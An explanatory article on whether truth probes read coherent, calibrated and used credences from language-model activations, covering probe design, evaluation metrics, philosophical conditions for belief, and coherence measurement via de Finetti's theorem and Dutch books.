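# Are credences read from a language model's activations coherent, calibrated and used by the model?

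## What is a credence read from a language model's activations?

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is fairly sure it will rain. Philosophers developed the idea for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. One way is to read the credence from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, rather than from what it writes. A researcher gives the model a statement, records some of the activations, and passes them to a probe, a small separate model trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probe returns a number, say 0.88, which the researcher takes as the model's credence in the statement.

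Saying that a model has credences is a substantial claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences, and they warn that the usual measurements, which rely on a model's answers, could be wrong even if models do have them. Probing doesn't rely on answers, but it needs access to the network's internals, so most of the experiments use open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run.

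### From a statement to an activation

A language model given the sentence "The city of Surat is located in India." first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. At each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector at "Surat" isn't affected by the later word "India", while the vector at the closing full stop can draw on the whole sentence. The model uses the final token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every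 token that could come next.

An activation is the vector a language model computes at a given layer and token. A model with 32 layers produces 320 activations for a ten-token sentence, each a list of thousands of numbers. A probe usually takes just one of these vectors as input, written h.

### Building a probe

Reading a credence starts with a set of statements whose truth values are known. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", Spanish–English word pairs and comparisons of numbers. They chose facts that their models had very likely learned, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth rather than how many facts it has learned. The researcher runs every statement through the model, stores the activation with its label (1 for true, 0 for false), and holds some statements back for testing. Dies, Fitelson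 and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use about 55% of their statements for training, 20% for adjusting the probe's outputs and 25% for testing. No city or drug appears in more than one part, so a probe can't score well on test statements about a city just because it was trained on other statements about that city.

Reading a credence also requires choosing a token and a layer. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs with an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They wrote two prompts that differed in one word, so that the final statement placed either Toronto or Chicago in Canada, and each prompt ended by asking for "TRUE" or "FALSE". They saved the activations from the Toronto prompt, then ran the Chicago prompt with one saved activation swapped in. They did this for each token and layer, measuring how far each swap moved the model towards "TRUE".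 The swaps that mattered were at the city name, at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Information about the whole statement could collect at the last word and punctuation, and they chose to read the activations over the punctuation mark, at layer 15. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

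Reading a credence from a fixed token position assumes that the signal is present there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that nobody has shown that a model carries the signal faithfully to the last token, and their own probe searches all the tokens of a statement. Across 16 open models, they often found the signal concentrated in the third quarter of the network's depth. Dies and colleagues train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

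The probe itself is short. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

With invented activations of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), weights w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5 give s = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far along it a statement lies. A score can be any number, so the logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

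$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of 2 means odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "true".

What the number estimates follows from how the researcher trained the probe. It is the chance that a statement carries the label "true", given its activation. The labels come from an atlas or a dictionary, and the model may disagree with both. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can check a map and mark it false, but that leaves open how the model has filed it. If the model has it wrong, the label trains the probe to correct the model instead of reporting it. (Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, does without truth labels and fits a direction to pairs of opposite statements.)

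### Logistic, mean-difference and three-class probes

Fitting a logistic probe means finding the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. The fit sets both the direction and the length of w, and the length determines how extreme the probabilities are.

A mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, requires no fitting. It sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. They argue that logistic regression can tilt w away from the direction of truth when some other feature of the sentences partly overlaps with that direction. The simple version of the probe computes a credence as σ(w·h) on activations centred at zero, but the size of the score w·h isn't tied to how often statements are true. If every activation in a network were twice as large, the difference of means would also double, the score would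 quadruple, and a credence of 0.88 would become 0.9997 with no change in what the activations encode. Support vector machines, which find the widest gap between the two groups, also return scores rather than probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) therefore adds Platt scaling, a logistic curve fitted to the scores afterwards.

Both kinds of probe place every sentence somewhere between false and true, which makes a value of 0.5 hard to read. The model may know nothing about the matter, the probe may have had too little training, or the sentence may have no truth value at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third group of statements about places, drugs and words that they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that a mean-difference probe could give high scores to sentences of this sort. Their three-class probe computes three linear scores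 (true against the rest, false against the rest, neither against the rest), rescales them to z₁, z₂ and z₃, and converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

Dies and colleagues apply this design to 12 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. A low probability of "true" no longer implies a high probability of "false", because the remainder can go to "neither".

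### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "confidence" for several quantities. The table illustrates them with invented values for a model that is asked whether the statement "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" is true or false. The statement is false, since Palembang is in Indonesia, and the model answers "False".

| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it | What it is about | Invented value |
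|---|---|---|---|
| Probe credence | A truth probe reads the activation of the statement | The statement is true | 0.12 |
| Output probability | The model's probability for the token "True" after "True or False?" | The next token is "True" | 0.30 |
| Stated probability | The number the model writes when asked how likely the statement is | The statement is true | 0.05 |
| Correctness estimate | A probe trained on the model's right and wrong answers | The model's own answer, "False", is correct | 0.81 |

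The 0.81 is fairly consistent with the 0.12, because a 0.81 chance that the answer "False" is correct means a 0.19 chance that the statement is true. All four numbers indicate that the statement is probably false and differ only in how strongly.

The correctness estimate is the easiest to mistake for a probe credence, since the formula can be identical. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also computes σ(w·h + b), but its training label records whether the model answered a question correctly. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 32 answers to each question from Llama and Gemma models and trains the probe on the share that are correct, so a question that the model gets right 47% of the time should yield 0.47. That number is a forecast of the model's performance, not a credence, because the probe uses only the question and there isn't yet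 a statement to have a credence in.

Teplica and colleagues point out that for open-ended questions, output probabilities mix uncertainty about an answer's content with uncertainty about its wording. A model with no uncertainty about the animal might split its probability between "grey squirrel" and "eastern gray squirrel". Forcing a choice between "True" and "False" removes most of the uncertainty about wording. The probability a model assigns to the text of a statement is an even worse guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B it correlated with truth at 0.85 for simple sentences about cities, but at −0.63 for the same sentences with "not" inserted. The correlation turns negative because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

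Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. They compared the models' stated confidence in their answers with the agreement among repeated answers and with a probe trained to predict that agreement. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two measures (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement). Confidence stated on a 0–100 scale also correlated only weakly (0.126) with confidence stated using five verbal labels. This second correlation is probably low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 answers on the numerical scale were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as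 the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe worked, so a number read from activations can depend a good deal on how the input is phrased.

### Ranking and level

Papers on probes often report a figure called AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

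$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in F}\left[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\right]$$

Here T is the set of true statements and F is the set of false ones. An AUC of 1 means that every true statement ranks above every false one, and guessing gives 0.5. For correctness probes, the same formula compares right answers with wrong ones. Kale found that the best correctness probes beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUC, on average over Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and three Qwen3 models.

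Only the order of the scores enters the formula. Any strictly increasing function of the score keeps that order and therefore keeps the AUC, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves pair by pair. Here are four statements with invented scores, turned into probabilities in three ways:

| Statement | Score s | σ(s) | σ(s + 3) | σ(s/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
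| A (true) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| B (false) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| C (true) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| D (false) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order in every column, so the AUC is always 0.75. But statement D gets 0.27, 0.88 or 0.48, depending on the column. Read as credences, these values would mean doubting D, being fairly sure of it, or having almost no view. A probe's AUC would support a claim that the model's activations separate true statements from false ones, but it gives no reason to prefer one column's credences to another's, because it depends only on how the statements are ranked.

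Credences can also be well calibrated but poor at separating true statements from false ones. For example, a forecaster who gives every statement a probability equal to the overall share of true statements is right on average but ranks no statement above another. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in their Qwen2.5 models after adjusting stated confidence to match observed frequencies. The adjusted confidence clustered near the share of correct answers and never rose above 0.50 in 9 of 10 test settings, so it looked well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

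Fitting a curve to held-out labels can correct the levels, and Dies and colleagues do this for all their probes. In their view, this lets a reader interpret the outputs as probabilities of the labels "true", "false" and "neither", but does not establish that the outputs are the model's own credences. Three kinds of test bear on whether they are. Coherence tests check whether the numbers for related statements obey the rules of probability, for instance whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Calibration tests check whether about 80% of the statements given 0.8 are true, including on subjects absent from the probe's training data. Use tests alter the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers change as they would if its belief had changed.

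## Why require coherence and use before calling a probed quantity a belief?

A probe returns a number between 0 and 1 for any sentence a researcher gives it, whether or not the model believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

| Condition | What it demands | Main reason for it |
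|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The credences are high for truths and low for falsehoods where the model should know the answer | True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | The credences obey the probability axioms, cover compound sentences and survive rewording | Rational credences do this, and so should a reliable measurement |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs on subjects where they have no labels |
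| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the role of a belief, when it produces output | Beliefs guide action |

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. They think that the more fully a representation meets the conditions, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. They leave open the possibility that no model has a belief-like representation, in which case they doubt that talking about a model's beliefs would help much.

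### Why look inside the model at all?

Economists can measure a person's credences without looking at the brain. They can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which the person picks. Or they can pay for forecasts. Suppose that someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If the person's real credence is p, the expected payment is

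$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on x, and it subtracts nothing when x = p, so a person expects the highest payment from announcing their actual credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 70 cents from announcing 1.

This works on someone who wants money. A language model can't receive the payment, and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. Decision theorists can also reconstruct credences from a person's preferences among gambles, but it isn't clear that models have preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models offer little behaviour to study, since they only output probabilities for tokens. That describes the models of 2024 better than today's, which also run code and carry out long tasks with software tools. The problem with payments remains, but researchers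 have far better access to a model's internals than to a person's brain. They can read every activation, change one and watch the output, then restart the model with no memory of the last question.

A language model trained to predict the next token could keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about some things because it helped them reproduce. Some sceptics think a model has no beliefs to find because it only predicts the next token, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the training objective with how the model meets it. Whether any model does keep track of truth is an empirical question.

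### What the conditions ask for in practice

Requiring accuracy has a precedent in Donald Davidson's philosophy of interpretation. Davidson argued that someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't connect the speaker's words to the world. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It applies first to easy matters, such as whether it's raining or whether there are chairs in the room. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require accuracy only on settled facts that the model should have learned. They exclude sentences such as "Humans have free will", which have no agreed label.

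David Lewis had a different version of charity, in which we ascribe to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. In principle this suits a model better, since a model trained on falsehoods ought to believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein still choose accuracy, because checking what is true is much easier than working out what a system should conclude from most of the internet.

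Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe reads a model's beliefs. In a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online, so an accurate probe could be tracking any of these properties. Some early probes that did well on plain sentences failed on sentences containing "not".

Researchers can test credences for coherence even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Coherence isn't enough to show that a probed quantity is a belief, though, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, can be roughly coherent too.

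Use is the hardest condition to specify. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The model's goal is obvious in this example, but in general the effect of a belief on behaviour depends on the goal. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. Unlike a test of coherence, a test of use therefore needs some assumption about the model's goal.

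### Two arguments for coherent credences

Philosophers have two well-known arguments that credences ought to obey the probability axioms. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A violates these axioms, because the two credences sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A is willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and someone with a credence of 0.3 in not-A will pay 30 cents for the opposite ticket. Suppose a bookmaker sells this person both:

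| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A pays | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Ticket on not-A pays | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Total cost of the tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookmaker makes 20 cents without knowing anything about A. If the credences summed to 0.8, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them.

Similar bets exist for other rules. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He would buy a ticket that pays $1 if she is both for 60 cents, and sell a ticket that pays $1 if she is an astrophysicist for 30 cents, which leaves him 30 cents down. If Sarah is both, the dollar he wins covers the dollar he owes, so he is still 30 cents down. If she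 is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses another dollar. If she isn't an astrophysicist, neither ticket pays and he again loses 30 cents.

The same post rejects the argument because the argument judges credences by the choices they lead to. A more basic problem for language models is that the argument assumes degrees of belief are linked to the odds at which someone would bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. A model that buys no tickets loses no money, though a researcher who bet at the probe's prices would lose 20 cents. That loss is a good reason not to rely on the probe's numbers, but it doesn't show that they aren't the model's credences.

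The accuracy-dominance argument needs no bets. It measures how far credences are from the truth by their squared error, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Compare the incoherent pair with the coherent pair (0.8, 0.2):

| Credences in A and not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 | 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 |

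The coherent pair is closer to the truth whether A is true or false. If we plot the two credences as a point in a square, the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0), the correct credences if A is true, to (0, 1), the correct credences if A is false. Moving (0.9, 0.3) to the nearest point on this line, (0.8, 0.2), brings it closer to both ends. In general, if two credences sum to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the squared error by e²/2 whether A is true or false. A pair already on the line can't be moved closer to both ends, because any point closer to one end is farther from the other.

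The philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this in 1998. For any set of credences that breaks the probability axioms, some set that obeys them is more accurate, whatever the world is like.

Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in A between about 0.776 and 0.806 have a lower squared error than (0.9, 0.3) whether A is true or false. Other ways of making the pair coherent can increase its error. For example, keeping the first number and lowering the second gives (0.9, 0.1), which has a squared error of 1.62 if A is false, compared with 1.30 for (0.9, 0.3).

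The gain from coherence is also small. Becoming coherent lowers the penalty by 0.02 here, while the penalty differs by 1.20 depending on whether A is true or false. The gain would be much larger, at 0.32, if the credences in A and not-A were both 0.9.

### Do the reasons for coherence carry over to a probe?

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. One comes from these theories of rational belief. They argue that if beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds, they should at least roughly match the best account of rational credence. The accuracy argument gives this some support, because incoherent credences are farther from the truth than they need to be, but it justifies only rough coherence. If a model's credences for opposite statements usually sum to 1.05, this adds 0.00125 to its squared error per pair, which would hardly affect its performance. Larger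 violations are harder to reconcile with the idea that accurate credences explain the model's success.

Another reason is that measurements should be consistent. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same credence as "Proust was French and Paris is in France", and "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the readings differ, they depend on the wording and not only on what the sentences describe. This is probably the best of the three reasons, because any instrument should give about the same reading when it measures the same thing twice, whether or not the model is rational or even has beliefs.

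Failing a coherence test doesn't show where the discrepancy comes from. The probe might be picking up word order, or the model might treat the two sentences differently, as people sometimes respond differently to two descriptions of the same choice. Passing isn't conclusive either. If a researcher defined the credence in not-A as 1 minus the probe's output for A, the two credences would always sum to 1, but no one would have learned how the model represents not-A. A probe that returned 0.5 for every sentence would also pass. Coherence is informative when the probe reads each sentence separately and the credences vary enough that the test could fail.

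The remaining reason is that coherence lets researchers understand the model as having one view of the world. If a probe returned very different credences for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be hard to say what the model believed. This reason assumes that the model has a single view. But language models learn from text by many people who contradict one another, and a model could reproduce several of their views without settling on one. In that case, the model would have no settled belief on the matter. A coherence test can reveal this, but it can't show that a single view must exist.

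### Why information isn't enough

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects such evidence with a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. If representation required only carrying information, a good probe would provide most of the evidence needed to show that a model represents truth.

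It is a low bar for belief, though. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of animal tracks in the snow. Someone can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife.

Use is meant to exclude such cases, and philosophers require something like it for representations in general. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun:

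- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding's test for information is a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs. The link is exact enough to calculate with. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

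where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected log loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

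To test for use, Harding proposes changing the activation so that any plausible stand-in for the later layers would recover less information about the property from it, while leaving everything else as it was. If the system was using the information, its performance should get worse. Both parts of this change are difficult, because no one knows exactly how the later layers read the property, and because one activation carries information about many properties, so removing one can damage others.

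The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can represent a word wrongly.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information condition, and their use conditions are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein drop Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant, since any representation of truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's list. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, suggests that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be conditions on belief but not on representation in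 general. That seems right, since a model can represent whether a noun is plural without handling "and" and "or" coherently.

Yetman also thinks both accounts of use are inadequate. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, but a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Herrmann and Levinstein require "a role appropriate for belief", and Yetman thinks they should say more about what that role is. On his account, the state must be a causal part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the behaviour must be robust to small changes in circumstances. For a truth probe, this suggests that changing a model's answer to one "True or false?" prompt is weak evidence of use. Better evidence would be changes in the model's recommendations,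 explanations and inferences that all fit the altered belief.

### Which models should be coherent?

To say that a model misrepresents something, we need a standard by which the representation is wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that researchers can't simply supply this standard themselves. If the model's function is to predict text, and a false representation helps it do so, then the representation is not an error by the standard of that function.

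Hofweber and colleagues use a similar point to argue that language models that have only gone through pre-training don't in general have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. So a representation of the world counts as a belief only if truth is part of what makes it correct. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and its internal states are correct when they help with that prediction. The model might build an accurate picture of the world as it learns, but an inaccurate picture that predicted the text better would do its job better.

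They think further training can change this. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. If the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a goal. Perception or training on text selected for being true could have the same effect. They concede that the link between ratings and truth may be looser than their argument needs, because raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true.

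Whether a model must be coherent depends on the same division. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which violate norms that apply to them, from arational ones, to which the norms don't apply. They argue that a purely pre-trained model is arational, like a toaster. If its training text contradicts itself often enough, the model may be right to give both A and not-A more than 0.5, because its task is to predict that text. A model trained to be truthful aims at accuracy, so Joyce's argument applies to it as it does to people.

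On this view, the same negation gap would mean different things in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version. Even in the tuned version, the gap would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the incoherent text the model learned from or from the ratings. To separate these two causes, Hofweber and colleagues point to related work in which they pre-train a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they control. The model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent the text is.

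Their argument depends on the idea that training gives internal states a purpose, which not everyone will accept. Herrmann and Levinstein's account doesn't need this idea, because it depends on whether a model actually represents truth and relies on it. A pre-trained model might do so because it helps with prediction.

### Objections to the conditions

People have beliefs even though their credences can be incoherent. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that no one concludes from this that humans can't assess conjunctions. The usual explanation is that people take a mental shortcut in certain cases. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that isolated failures by language models may have similar explanations. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry",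 for instance, because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters.

Herrmann and Levinstein can accept all this, since they ask for approximate coherence. But the comparison with people is limited, because what people say and do gives us plenty of evidence that they have beliefs, and a few incoherent answers hardly count against it. With a newly trained probe, coherence is part of the evidence that it has found a belief at all, so incoherence counts more heavily against that claim. The pattern of errors also matters. Small errors spread over many sentences fit an imperfect believer, while failure on every sentence with "not" suggests that the probe has found something other than truth.

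Philosophers who explain belief through behaviour raise a different objection. Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well. On that view, a model could have beliefs even if no probe ever found a representation of truth inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't need internal representations, but they defend their conditions as suited to language models, because researchers have good access to a model's internals and its behaviour is harder to interpret.

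Grzankowski and colleagues consider a less demanding internal account, based on Jerry Fodor's, in which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the causal powers that beliefs have in everyday psychology. They suggest that such a state could be a real but minimal kind of belief, even if human belief involves more. This account makes use central and doesn't list coherence. But the causal role of a belief presumably includes supporting inferences, and a state couldn't do that for long if it didn't fit the logic of "not" and "and".

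It is also possible to accept coherence as a norm of rationality and deny that it is a condition for having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues take this position. They calculate a credence from the model's answers to "Is it the case that A?", dividing the probability of answering yes, in any wording, by the combined probability of yes and no. If yes-type answers have a probability of 0.54, no-type answers 0.06 and evasive answers the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. Nothing in the definition forces the credence in not-A to be 0.1. If it comes out at 0.3, the model has credences of 0.9 and 0.3, and is less rational for it. (They intend the definition only for models that don't lie.)

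The two classical arguments fit this position well, because both are criticisms of someone with incoherent credences and so allow that such a person could exist. Davidson would disagree, at least about extreme cases. He thought that a state that didn't fit into a largely coherent system of other states wouldn't be a belief.

This dispute matters less when credences are read with a probe. On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, the model's answers determine its credence, so any incoherence belongs to the model. A probe is separate from the model and may measure something other than belief, and incoherence is one sign that it does. A researcher can therefore require coherence as evidence that a probe measures belief, while accepting that a believer can be incoherent.

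Uniformity is the easiest condition to question, since it seems to help the investigator more than the model. A model could track truth in one way for geography and another for arithmetic, and it might function well if its later layers could use both. Herrmann and Levinstein largely agree. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that what counts as uniform will change with the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers for more complex sentences, which could mean that a model evaluates A and B separately before it evaluates "A and B". A method that selected the right layer for each kind of sentence could be uniform even if no single probe was.

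A probe that works only on geography may still be reading real beliefs about geography. But researchers can't use it to learn what the model believes about medicine, and reading a model's beliefs would be most useful in subjects that lack reliable labels.

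## How is the incoherence of a set of credences measured?

A coherence test needs several related sentences. Let A be "Surat is in India" and B be "Oslo is in Norway", and suppose that a probe returns these invented credences:

| Sentence | Credence |
|---|---|
| A | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A or B (or both) | 0.85 |

None of these numbers looks odd on its own, but no probability distribution could produce all four.

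### The rules for "not", "and" and "or"

The negation gap, |p(A) + p(not-A) − 1|, measures how far credences violate the rule for "not". The bettor who lost money to the bookmaker had credences of 0.9 and 0.3, which have a gap of 0.2.

"A and B" can't be more probable than either of its parts, so here it can be at most 0.8. It can't be very improbable either. A has a 0.1 chance of being false and B a 0.2 chance, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.3, which leaves at least 0.7 for both being true. In general,

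$$\max(0,\ p(A)+p(B)-1) \;\le\; p(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p(A),\ p(B))$$

The probe's 0.6 is 0.1 too low. The matching bounds for "or" are

$$\max(p(A),\ p(B)) \;\le\; p(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; \min(1,\ p(A)+p(B))$$

This puts the disjunction between 0.9 and 1, so the probe's 0.85 is 0.05 too low.

The sum rule ties all four credences together. Adding p(A) and p(B) counts the case where both are true twice, so

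$$p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B) - p(A \text{ and } B)$$

The right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1, and the probe returned 0.85 for the disjunction, so the sum rule is off by 0.25. Raising the conjunction to 0.7 and the disjunction to 0.9 would bring each within its own bounds, but the sum rule would still be off by 0.1, because a conjunction of 0.7 requires a disjunction of 1.

Equivalent sentences should also get equal credence when the equivalence is less obvious, as with "not both A and B" and "not-A or not-B". More generally, if one sentence implies another, the first shouldn't get a higher credence than the second.

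### Checking every rule at once

Testing rules one at a time can miss an incoherent set. Suppose the credence that each of three candidates will win an election is 0.5, and the credence that any two of them will both win is 0. Each pair satisfies the bounds for "and". But if no two can win together, the three credences in winning can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5.

Bruno de Finetti's coherence theorem gives a check that misses nothing. It starts from possible worlds, which are the ways the basic statements could be true or false together. A and B have four:

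| World | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set of credences is coherent exactly when the worlds can be assigned nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so that each sentence's credence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. In the example, the world where both A and B are true must have a weight of 0.6. The world where only A is true must then have 0.3, to bring A up to 0.9, and the world where only B is true must have 0.2, to bring B up to 0.8. These weights add up to 1.1, so the world where neither is true would need a weight of −0.1.

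A computer can search for such weights by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The method either finds the weights or proves that none exist.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses a geometric form of the same idea throughout. Each row of the table is a point, and the coherent sets of credences are all the weighted averages of these points. For just A, B and "A and B", the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to the four inequalities for "and": p(A and B) is at least 0, at least p(A) + p(B) − 1, at most p(A) and at most p(B). Credences in these three sentences are therefore coherent exactly when they satisfy all four inequalities.

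If no weights exist, some combination of bets at the probe's prices makes a guaranteed profit. In the example, a bettor can sell two tickets, one paying 25 cents if A is true and one paying 25 cents if B is true, for 42.5 cents in total, and buy similar tickets on "A and B" and "A or B" for 36.25 cents. The number of true statements among A and B always equals the number among "A and B" and "A or B", so the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps the difference of 6.25 cents.

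*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring language models by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This score is 0 only for coherent credences, and here it is 0.0625. It can also be interpreted without betting, because by the duality theorem of linear programming it equals the smallest t such that changing each credence by at most t could make the set coherent.

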